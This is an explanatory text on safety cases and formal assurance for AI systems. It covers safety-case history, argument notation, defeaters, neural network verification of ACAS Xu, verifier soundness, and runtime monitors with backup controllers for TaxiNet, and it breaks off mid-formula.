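# Formal Assurance and Safety Cases for AI Systems

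## What a safety case is, and what a proof can add to it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in given conditions. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military aircraft and, more recently, AI systems, usually so that a regulator or a senior manager can decide whether the system may operate. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" when the argument is about another property, such as security.

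Formal assurance means establishing an exactly stated property by mathematical proof or exhaustive check, or enforcing it with a verified mechanism. A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case. Most of the difficulty is in connecting a proof about a mathematical model to a safety case about a real machine in a particular place with people around it.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, wrote that a safety case should give a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" in a particular context. Absolute safety is unattainable, so the writers have to compare the risk with an agreed level. They have to specify the context because almost anything is dangerous if misused (Kelly's example is a house brick). Companies most often neglect the argument. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and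 almost no explanation of how the analysis bore on safety, and concluded that a document called a safety case can lack the argument needed to make it one.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) stresses that engineers should begin the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system. It criticizes much of the recent work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) for concentrating on deployment.

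### Piper Alpha and the Nimrod

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, but a disaster on a North Sea oil platform did much to spread them. On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed the platform, Piper Alpha, and killed 167 people. The judge Lord Cullen led a two-year public inquiry, which made 106 recommendations according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine.

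Regulations of 1992 put some of the main ones into law. They required the operator of every installation in British waters to send a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. The operator had to show that it had adequate systems for managing health and safety, and that it had reduced the risk to personnel from major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After 30 November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation without a case that HSE had accepted. Previously, the regulator had written detailed rules and an operator claimed safety by following them, but now the operator had to make the argument that its installation was safe.

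HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk and general support among managers, at a cost to the industry of £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. HSE was judging its own regime, though it hired researchers from Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers. The effect of the regulations is also hard to separate from the effect of the shock of the disaster. Of the 21 companies in the managers' survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others credited Cullen's report.

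The method can also fail badly. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking or overflowing fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. According to its executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fatal hazard was among them, and the ministry's team later classified it as "Tolerable". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

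*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) called this culture "paper safety". Very few of the personnel and engineers at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry later rejected that idea. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" when engineers use them properly.

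### A robot in a warehouse

Consider a robot that carries goods along aisles where people also walk. It travels at 2 m/s. When it detects a person ahead, it takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking rate a, the distance it needs is

v·t + v²/(2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 m.

An engineer can therefore prove that if the robot detects the person at 1.5 m, it always stops, with 10 cm to spare.

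The proof is one piece of a larger argument. The robot stops before it reaches a person if it detects the person from at least 1.5 m away and then stops within 1.5 m. Test results might support the claim about detection, and the proof supports the claim about stopping.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams. The two main notations use different names for much the same parts. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines its current form. The London consultancy Adelard uses the other, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra describe in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*.

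| Role in the argument | GSN | CAE | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineers assert | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The robot stops before it reaches a person |
| How the reasoning runs | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Divide the claim into detecting the person and stopping in time |
| What the reasoning rests on | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Detection tests; the stopping-distance proof |
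| What must be true for the reasoning to work | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Side claim | The floor is dry |

GSN also has symbols for context, such as the robot's model number and the warehouse layout, and for justifications, which explain why the author chose a claim or strategy. A line with a solid arrowhead links a claim to its support, and one with a hollow arrowhead links it to its context or assumptions. SCSC points out that drawing an argument makes it easier to inspect but doesn't make it true. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and warned of the "false comfort in complexity".

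The last row of the table leaves out a disagreement over whether assumptions need evidence. SCSC defines an assumption as a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step to be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one, and for evidence to support the side claims that make the step deductive. For the robot, somebody would have to show that the floor stays dry.

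Suppose nobody does, and a cleaner mops the aisle. On the wet floor the robot brakes at only 1 m/s², so it needs 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4 m to stop. It detects a person at 1.5 m, reacts on time, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the person at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a braking rate of 2 m/s², which the robot could not reach on the wet floor.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, or a step in the argument for it, might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds, as does *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the robot ran into a dummy on a wet floor. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the claim without showing that it is false. For example, the engineers measured the braking rate only on dry concrete. In GSN, a reviewer draws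 a challenge as a dashed arrow to the disputed part, and puts a cross through that part if the challenge succeeds.

The engineers can then change the robot, narrow the claim to dry floors and show that the warehouse will enforce this limit, or find evidence that the worry is unfounded. They can also openly accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case to contain doubts, provided its authors have searched thoroughly for them, made a conscious decision about each one they found, and left none that would credibly change the conclusion. The Nimrod's hazard list fell far short of this standard, with 40% of its entries still open at handover.

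### The main kinds of formal assurance

In theorem proving, an engineer writes the model and the desired property in a formal logic, and software checks every step of the proof that the model has the property. A single theorem can cover infinitely many cases. For example, the general form of the robot's stopping theorem holds for every combination of speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a for which v·t + v²/(2a) is less than the detection distance.

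Model checking automatically examines every state a model can reach. Engineers might describe the robot's control software as a set of modes (driving, braking, stopped) and check that no sequence of events leads from a detection back to driving without a stop in between. Probabilistic model checkers also compute how likely an outcome is.

Neural network verification proves that a network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range. If the robot uses a camera and a neural network to find people, an engineer could try to prove that dimming a particular image by up to 10% never makes the network miss the person in it. The engineer could not prove in the same way that the network recognises people in general, because nobody can define the range of all images with a person in them.

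A runtime monitor is software that checks a system as it runs and reports or blocks behaviour outside stated limits. The robot's monitor could measure wheel grip and limit the speed to 1.5 m/s on a wet floor. The robot would then need 0.3 + 1.125 = 1.425 m to stop, so it would again stop in time. Some designs add a simple, trusted backup controller that takes over when the monitor detects that the main one is unsafe.

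A proof certificate reduces the need to trust the tool that found a proof. It records the proof in a form that a small, trusted program can check quickly. The tool may be large and contain errors, but an invalid proof would still have to pass the check.

In civil aviation, the guidance document DO-333 already sets out how developers can use formal methods in the certification of aircraft software. NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to produce worked case studies for applicants and certification authorities.

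### Four conditions for using a proof

A proof supports a safety claim only if the specification captures what safety requires, the model matches the system, the checking tool is sound, and the operating conditions hold. In a safety case, each of these conditions is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The specification is the exact statement of the property to be proved. For the robot, the property is that it comes to rest within 1.5 m after detecting a person. This is enough if the person stands still, but a person who walks towards the robot is a defeater. At a walking pace of 1 m/s on a dry floor, the two meet about half a second after detection, while the robot is still moving at about 1.3 m/s. The theorem still holds, because the robot would otherwise have stopped within 1.4 m. The engineers proved a property of the robot alone, when safety depended on the gap between the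 robot and the moving person.

Aviation provides some evidence about how often this condition fails. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements, even though the industry does very little formal verification. They trace all the failures to the requirements and the analysis behind them. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. On this record, a proof strengthens the step that was already the strongest. However, the aviation industry has slow, expensive and well-practised methods of checking conventional software, and developers of learned systems have nothing comparable.

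The model also has to match the robot as built. The proof assumes a reaction time of 0.2 s, and an engineer has to support that number with measurements on the real robot under realistic load. A defeater would be a log in which the onboard computer takes 0.3 s because it is running other tasks. The robot then needs 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 m to stop and overshoots. The timing evidence has to be good because, at this speed, an extra delay of only 0.05 s uses up the 10 cm margin.

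Soundness of the checking tool means that the tool never accepts a false proof. A possible defeater is a rounding error that makes the tool accept an inequality that narrowly fails. A person could catch this by hand in a sum with two terms, but no one can redo the calculation for a neural network with thousands of units. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that software tools that produce certification evidence generally have to be qualified, meaning shown to be dependable, and that formal tools rarely have been. A related NASA study simulated the qualification of one model checker, Kind 2. Proof certificates reduce the problem because only the small program that checks them needs this scrutiny.

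The operating conditions are the situations for which the engineers claim safety, and here the defeater is the wet floor. The boundary between the operating conditions and the model is not sharp, because the braking rate depends on both the tyres and the floor. It helps to ask who can change each of them. The manufacturer chooses the tyres, while the warehouse staff mop the floor long after the manufacturer has finished the proof. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classes environmental uncertainties beyond the developer's control as contextual doubt, and suggests monitoring during operation as one way to manage them. In another 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assumptions about the environment as often the most difficult and fault-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

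### Why AI strains both methods

Even if all four conditions hold, the robot can still hit someone, because the theorem applies only if the robot detects the person. The other branch of the argument covers everything up to that detection, and in a modern robot that branch may well depend on a neural network.

The network's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line design. Training adjusts millions or even billions of numerical weights until the network performs well on examples, and the developers hope that it will do as well on similar cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that traditional assurance depends on near-complete understanding of how the critical components work, and they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. An engineer can explain why the brakes stop the robot, but can only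 point to test results for the detector.

Bloomfield and Rushby's preferred remedy is to trust the learned component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can verify. A laser scanner that halts the robot for any object within range would be such a guard, since it does not have to recognise people. They acknowledge that this remedy is limited because many guards also have to perceive the world. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, can hardly recognise other vehicles without machine learning of its own.

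The next difficulty is writing the specification. "Comes to rest within 1.5 m" translates directly into mathematics, but "detects every person" would require a mathematical definition of what a person looks like to a camera. Specification is even harder for general-purpose models, because their developers often do not know where customers will deploy them and so cannot carry out the hazard analysis that normally produces safety requirements. Evaluators may also lack an agreed right answer to test against. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that evaluators then tend to argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. This argument can be reasonable, but nobody may ever have certified that baseline.

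Models also change often. Once engineers have validated a design, a traditional safety case stays largely settled until that design changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model from an outside supplier, who may update it without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the version that the safety case describes. Developers also discover some of a model's capabilities only after training, which can add hazards that no one had listed. If the robot's manufacturer retrains the detector, a certificate for the old network does not cover the new one, and the engineers have to repeat the detection tests or show why the old results still apply. They can keep the stopping proof unless the new network runs slowly enough to push the reaction time above 0.2 s.

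## A collision-avoidance neural network checked by proof

Some neural networks do a job simple enough for engineers to specify exactly. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It takes measurements of another aircraft (the intruder) and advises the drone to turn or carry on. It belongs to the ACAS X family, a planned successor to TCAS, which all large commercial aircraft must carry.

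The original design uses a lookup table that holds a score for every possible advisory in every situation. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for current avionics computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. In simulations reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table. A set of 45 small networks needs less than 3 MB.

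The networks save memory but create a problem for certification. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts a continuous range of inputs, so a wrong advisory could lie between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a stated range. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes avoiding neural networks altogether by shrinking the table into diagrams of yes/no decisions, with its own verification method.

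Each of the 45 networks has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to either side at 1.5° per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3° per second. Each network has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 units in total, and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

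### From a safety property to a search

One property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. In that situation the network should never advise "clear of conflict". They defined the situation with exact limits:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead.
- Its heading is almost opposite to the drone's (a difference of at least 3.10 radians).
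- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

To check the property, Reluplex adds the constraint that the score for "clear of conflict" is the lowest of the five, which would violate the property, and searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints. Any such input is a counterexample. If Reluplex establishes that none exists, the property holds throughout the region.

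The search would be easy if the network were linear, because the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, solves systems of linear constraints efficiently. The network is nonlinear because it uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes max(0, z) from a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values. A ReLU is active when z is positive and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the solver fixes every ReLU as active or inactive, the network becomes linear, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

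Reluplex tries to avoid most of these combinations:

1. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first lets them disagree.
2. It uses simplex steps to bring every variable within its allowed range.
3. It repairs ReLUs whose two variables disagree, which may push other variables out of range again.
4. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active case and an inactive case.
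5. It uses the narrower ranges in each case to work out the states of other ReLUs without splitting on them.

Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

### A two-unit network by hand

Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 2, two hidden units a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, x − 1), y = a − 2b.

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.2. The simplest method is to pass intervals through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 2, a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. The highest y these intervals allow is 2 − 2 × 0 = 2, so they do not prove the property. The bound is loose because it combines a = 2, which requires x = 2, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

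A full case split gives the exact answer:

| Unit a | Unit b | Range of x | Output y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 1 to 2 | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | Impossible | – | – |

In every case y is at most 1.2, so the property holds. But the number of cases doubles with every unit, so newer tools try to check fewer. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines, so that the bounds still reflect how both units depend on x.

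In the example, a never rises above the line ⅔(x + 1), which joins its values at x = −1 and x = 2. Similarly, b never falls below the line k(x − 1) for any slope k between 0 and 1. With k = ⅓,

y ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − ⅔(x − 1) = 4/3 ≈ 1.33.

This bound is much better than 2 but still above 1.2, so the tool branches on unit a. If x is negative, both units are inactive and y = 0. If x is zero or more, a equals x, and choosing k = ½ gives y ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, and the proof needed two cases instead of four.

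The α in the tool's name refers to its search for the best slopes, such as k, and the β to its use of each branch's extra condition in the bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best tools all combine such bounds with branching and run on graphics processors.

No such improvement can make every network easy to check. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic, into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three parts is true. If the parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression

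1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network can compute this for n clauses and add up the results. Its output reaches n only if some input makes every clause true, so a fast method for checking all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Unless P = NP, the running time of any complete verifier must grow faster than any polynomial on some networks. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be far from it.

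### What the proofs found

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Clear of conflict" scores below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, counterexamples on 35 | 23 hours |
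| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved on all | 8 hours |
| 4. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead, moving away but slower than the drone | 42 | Proved on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. A particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
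| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The two properties with counterexamples failed for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The fault was therefore in the specification, one of the four conditions that a proof depends on.

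VNN-COMP still uses these ten properties. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the 116-second limit for each, including the five that Reluplex had failed to settle. They proved the property for 139 combinations and found counterexamples for the other 47. α,β-CROWN finished many of the proofs in about two seconds, though it ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor.

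### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A verifier can prove something false about the network it checks. The mathematics behind most of these tools assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. If one layer of a network adds 1 to that number and the next subtracts 16,777,216, the network always outputs 0, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove that it always outputs 1. Ordinary networks seldom contain numbers this large, but much smaller rounding errors can change the verdict when an output is close to its limit.

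Rounding errors can be a defeater both in the verifier's calculations and in those of the network on the aircraft, and Reluplex was exposed to both. Exact arithmetic would have made Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers, measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the original equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence but did not guarantee soundness.

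PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers changed their rules because earlier editions had accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise because borderline cases can still depend on how a particular computer runs the network.

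Bugs cause wrong verdicts too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. These totals include missing counterexamples. False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples, because anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, while the organisers usually accept a claimed proof unless another tool refutes it. On one set of 200 problems, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so ACT's higher score could mean either that it was better or that it was unsound. Other sets include problems with known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples to expose such errors.

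Proof certificates would be a stronger remedy. Katz and colleagues suggested them in 2017, and the competition's organisers hope eventually to require them. They would be especially useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which took second place in 2026 with no recorded errors but was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A certificate for exact arithmetic would still not cover rounding on the aircraft's own computer. Engineers could account for that by proving the property with a margin larger than any rounding error the computer can produce.

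### Do the aircraft stay apart?

Even a perfect proof about the network's output may provide little assurance against collisions. In the property about an approaching intruder, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they meet within about 0.93 seconds. A strong turn at 980 feet per second would move the drone sideways by only about 22 feet in that time. "Clear of conflict" would certainly be the wrong advice. But if the aircraft are at the same altitude, even the right advice comes too late, and the drone's safety depends on the advisories it received many seconds earlier.

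Closed-loop verification examines the whole encounter. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that the ACAS Xu networks lacked a proof that no collision can happen, whatever the starting positions, and tries to show that the controller prevents near mid-air collisions. Such a proof has to follow the aircraft step by step from a set of possible positions and speeds. At each step, it finds every advisory the network might give and calculates where the aircraft could be when the network next runs. It has to overestimate the set of possible positions so that it misses none. These overestimates accumulate, and after enough steps the proof may fail even if the real aircraft would always miss each other.

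Katz and colleagues had suggested another approach, combining proofs about the networks with earlier researchers' analysis of an ACAS X controller in table form. That analysis had identified regions from which no collision could occur.

In a third approach, engineers define a set of safe states and prove that the system can never leave it in a single step. A system that starts in the set therefore stays there, so engineers don't need to follow the encounter. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems, with the controller and a model of the system's motion combined in one network. Three tools settled all of them, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. These were small control tasks with two to six variables, and the networks had at most about 4,000 parameters. For ACAS Xu, the model of motion would also have to include an intruder whose pilot is free to turn.

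### The safety case around the networks

Suppose an operator claims that its drone will stay clear of other aircraft in a certain airspace. The Reluplex proofs would only partly support the second claim below.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect the intruder and measure its position and motion accurately | Flight tests, including poor weather and small aircraft |
| The networks give acceptable advisories | **Proofs of the ten properties**, plus evidence for situations they do not cover |
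| The onboard computer reproduces the verified networks | Tests on the real hardware; an analysis of rounding |
| The pilot or autopilot makes the advised turn in time | Measured response times |
| The intruder does not cancel the manoeuvre by turning the same way | Data on how other aircraft behave, with and without collision avoidance |
| Timely, correct turns keep the aircraft apart | Closed-loop proofs or simulations |

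Robustness proofs connect the first claim to the second by showing how large a measurement error can be before the advisory changes. Katz and colleagues tested five inputs to one network. Changing any of the five by up to 0.025 did not alter the advisory, but a change of 0.05 could alter it for two of them. Five points are too few to support a claim about the whole range of inputs, and someone would still have to show that sensor errors stay within the proven limit.

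The proofs also don't fully cover their own row. Most of the ten properties apply to narrow regions, and proofs about such regions, even combined, don't establish that the networks agree with the lookup table everywhere. For the remaining situations, the operator would have to rely on simulation, as with the original table.

### Aviation rules for machine learning

As of early December 2026, aviation has no finished standard for certifying learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce one, which will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

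The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has moved further, though mostly through guidance and proposals. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. These cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will add reinforcement learning and generative AI later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). The specifications would therefore cover networks trained to imitate a table, like those of ACAS Xu. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In September 2026 it was still moving towards those requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

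EASA's guidance distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). An ACAS Xu that only advised a remote pilot would probably count as Level 1, and one that steered the drone itself would be at a higher level. The guidance covered only the first two levels until June 2026, when EASA (2026) published a draft that extends it to Level 3 and invited comments until 12 August.

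EASA (2026) wants evidence that each of these systems performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operating conditions. That evidence includes requirements, verification, robustness tests and monitoring in service. A proof could supply some of the verification. But EASA holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process, so developers also have to document how they selected and checked the training data.

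### Larger networks and language models

The methods now work on some networks thousands of times larger than those of ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of VNN-COMP 2026. The competition grew from eight teams and 16 regular sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 sets in 2026.

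The largest network in 2026 was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerned small changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel. These properties are much weaker than the ACAS Xu properties, which cover whole regions of physically meaningful situations.

A network's architecture, as well as its size, can make proof difficult. Language models are built on the transformer, whose operations are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. The 123 proofs out of 200 mentioned above were for image-recognising transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The designers of these networks had used fewer layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make the problems manageable.

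Some researchers have tried to shorten proofs about transformers by first working out how the network does its job. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this approach to prove lower bounds on accuracy, over all inputs, for one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. With 64 possible numbers in each of four positions, checking every input would take 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. An explanation of the network's mechanism can be used to prove the bound for many inputs at once. More faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, so the length and tightness of a proof also measure how good the explanation is.

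No explanation accounts for every weight. The unexplained weights add small errors with no apparent pattern, and a worst-case proof has to assume that all these errors are harmful. The errors also compound through the network. *Compact Proofs* identifies them as a key obstacle and suggests that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be guarantees.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify a full language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The goal is to show that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. However, it depends on multiplying an error estimate by a safety factor of 2. The researchers chose that factor because it produced no false certificates in 450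 tests, whereas a factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples but allowed some errors. An engineer would have to treat the result as test evidence, because nothing proves that the factor is large enough for new inputs.

Developers seldom publish the size of frontier models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, over 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers usually handle large networks by giving up completeness, so they stay sound but may fail to prove a true property.

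The number of possible inputs is a separate problem. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try all of them in the worst case. To prove anything about every permitted input, engineers need a compact formal description of those inputs, such as a grammar. ACAS Xu needed only upper and lower limits on five measurements.

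## A taxiing aircraft guarded by a monitor and a backup controller

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft on the ground. Its inputs are colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers each. From each image, it estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image.

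The benchmark in *SAVER* (2024) has a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. If the aircraft is p metres from the centreline and points θ degrees away from it, the steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

When the aircraft is 5 m from the centreline and pointing 10° away from it, the controller steers 8.1° back towards it. If TaxiNet estimates the angle correctly but wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the centreline, the controller steers back by only 4.4°.

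Nobody can write a full specification for TaxiNet because, as with the warehouse robot's detector, one position can produce countless images, depending on the sun, the weather, the camera and the state of the paint. But engineers can specify which errors are harmless. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) derives these specifications from models of the controller and the aircraft's motion. For example, when the aircraft is far to the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible outputs are acceptable, because each makes the controller turn left. The project's industrial partner uses such specifications to help set requirements for the network. Testers can check whether the network meets them on images with known positions, but a proof would again have to cover every possible image.

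### The Simplex architecture

Since nobody can prove that TaxiNet is always right, engineers can instead try to keep the aircraft safe when it is wrong. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a standard way to do this, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. The main controller does the normal work. It can be complex or learned, and the safety argument does not rely on it. Here it consists of TaxiNet and the steering law.
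2. A runtime monitor repeatedly checks the state of the system, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline.
3. A switching rule determines when the main controller loses control and when it may have it back.
4. A backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, then keeps the system safe. On a taxiway it might just brake to a halt.

The engineers have to verify only the last three parts, so they can retrain the network without invalidating the proof, as long as the proof's assumptions about the aircraft's motion still hold.

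ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this kind of arrangement for aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017 for drones and widened it in 2021 to aircraft systems in general. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. An applicant can use the standard to argue that the monitor, the switch and the recovery function bound the aircraft's behaviour, but must still show that they do so for the particular aircraft.

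Taxiing is a relatively easy case because a stationary aircraft is usually safe. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup controller has to be able to fly it. Even on the ground, an aircraft that stops on an active runway is a hazard to others.

### Switching while the backup can still recover

The backup controller can rescue the aircraft only from some states. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the aircraft is still in one of those states, no matter what the main controller does between checks.

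Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, put the edges of the taxiway 8 m from the centreline. Suppose that the backup brakes in a straight line at 1 m/s² and that the aircraft never points more than 20° away from the centreline. Suppose also that up to one second passes between the aircraft crossing the monitor's limit and the brakes taking hold. If the limit is d metres from the centreline, the aircraft stays on the taxiway when

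d + (v·t + v²/(2a)) × sin 20° ≤ 8.

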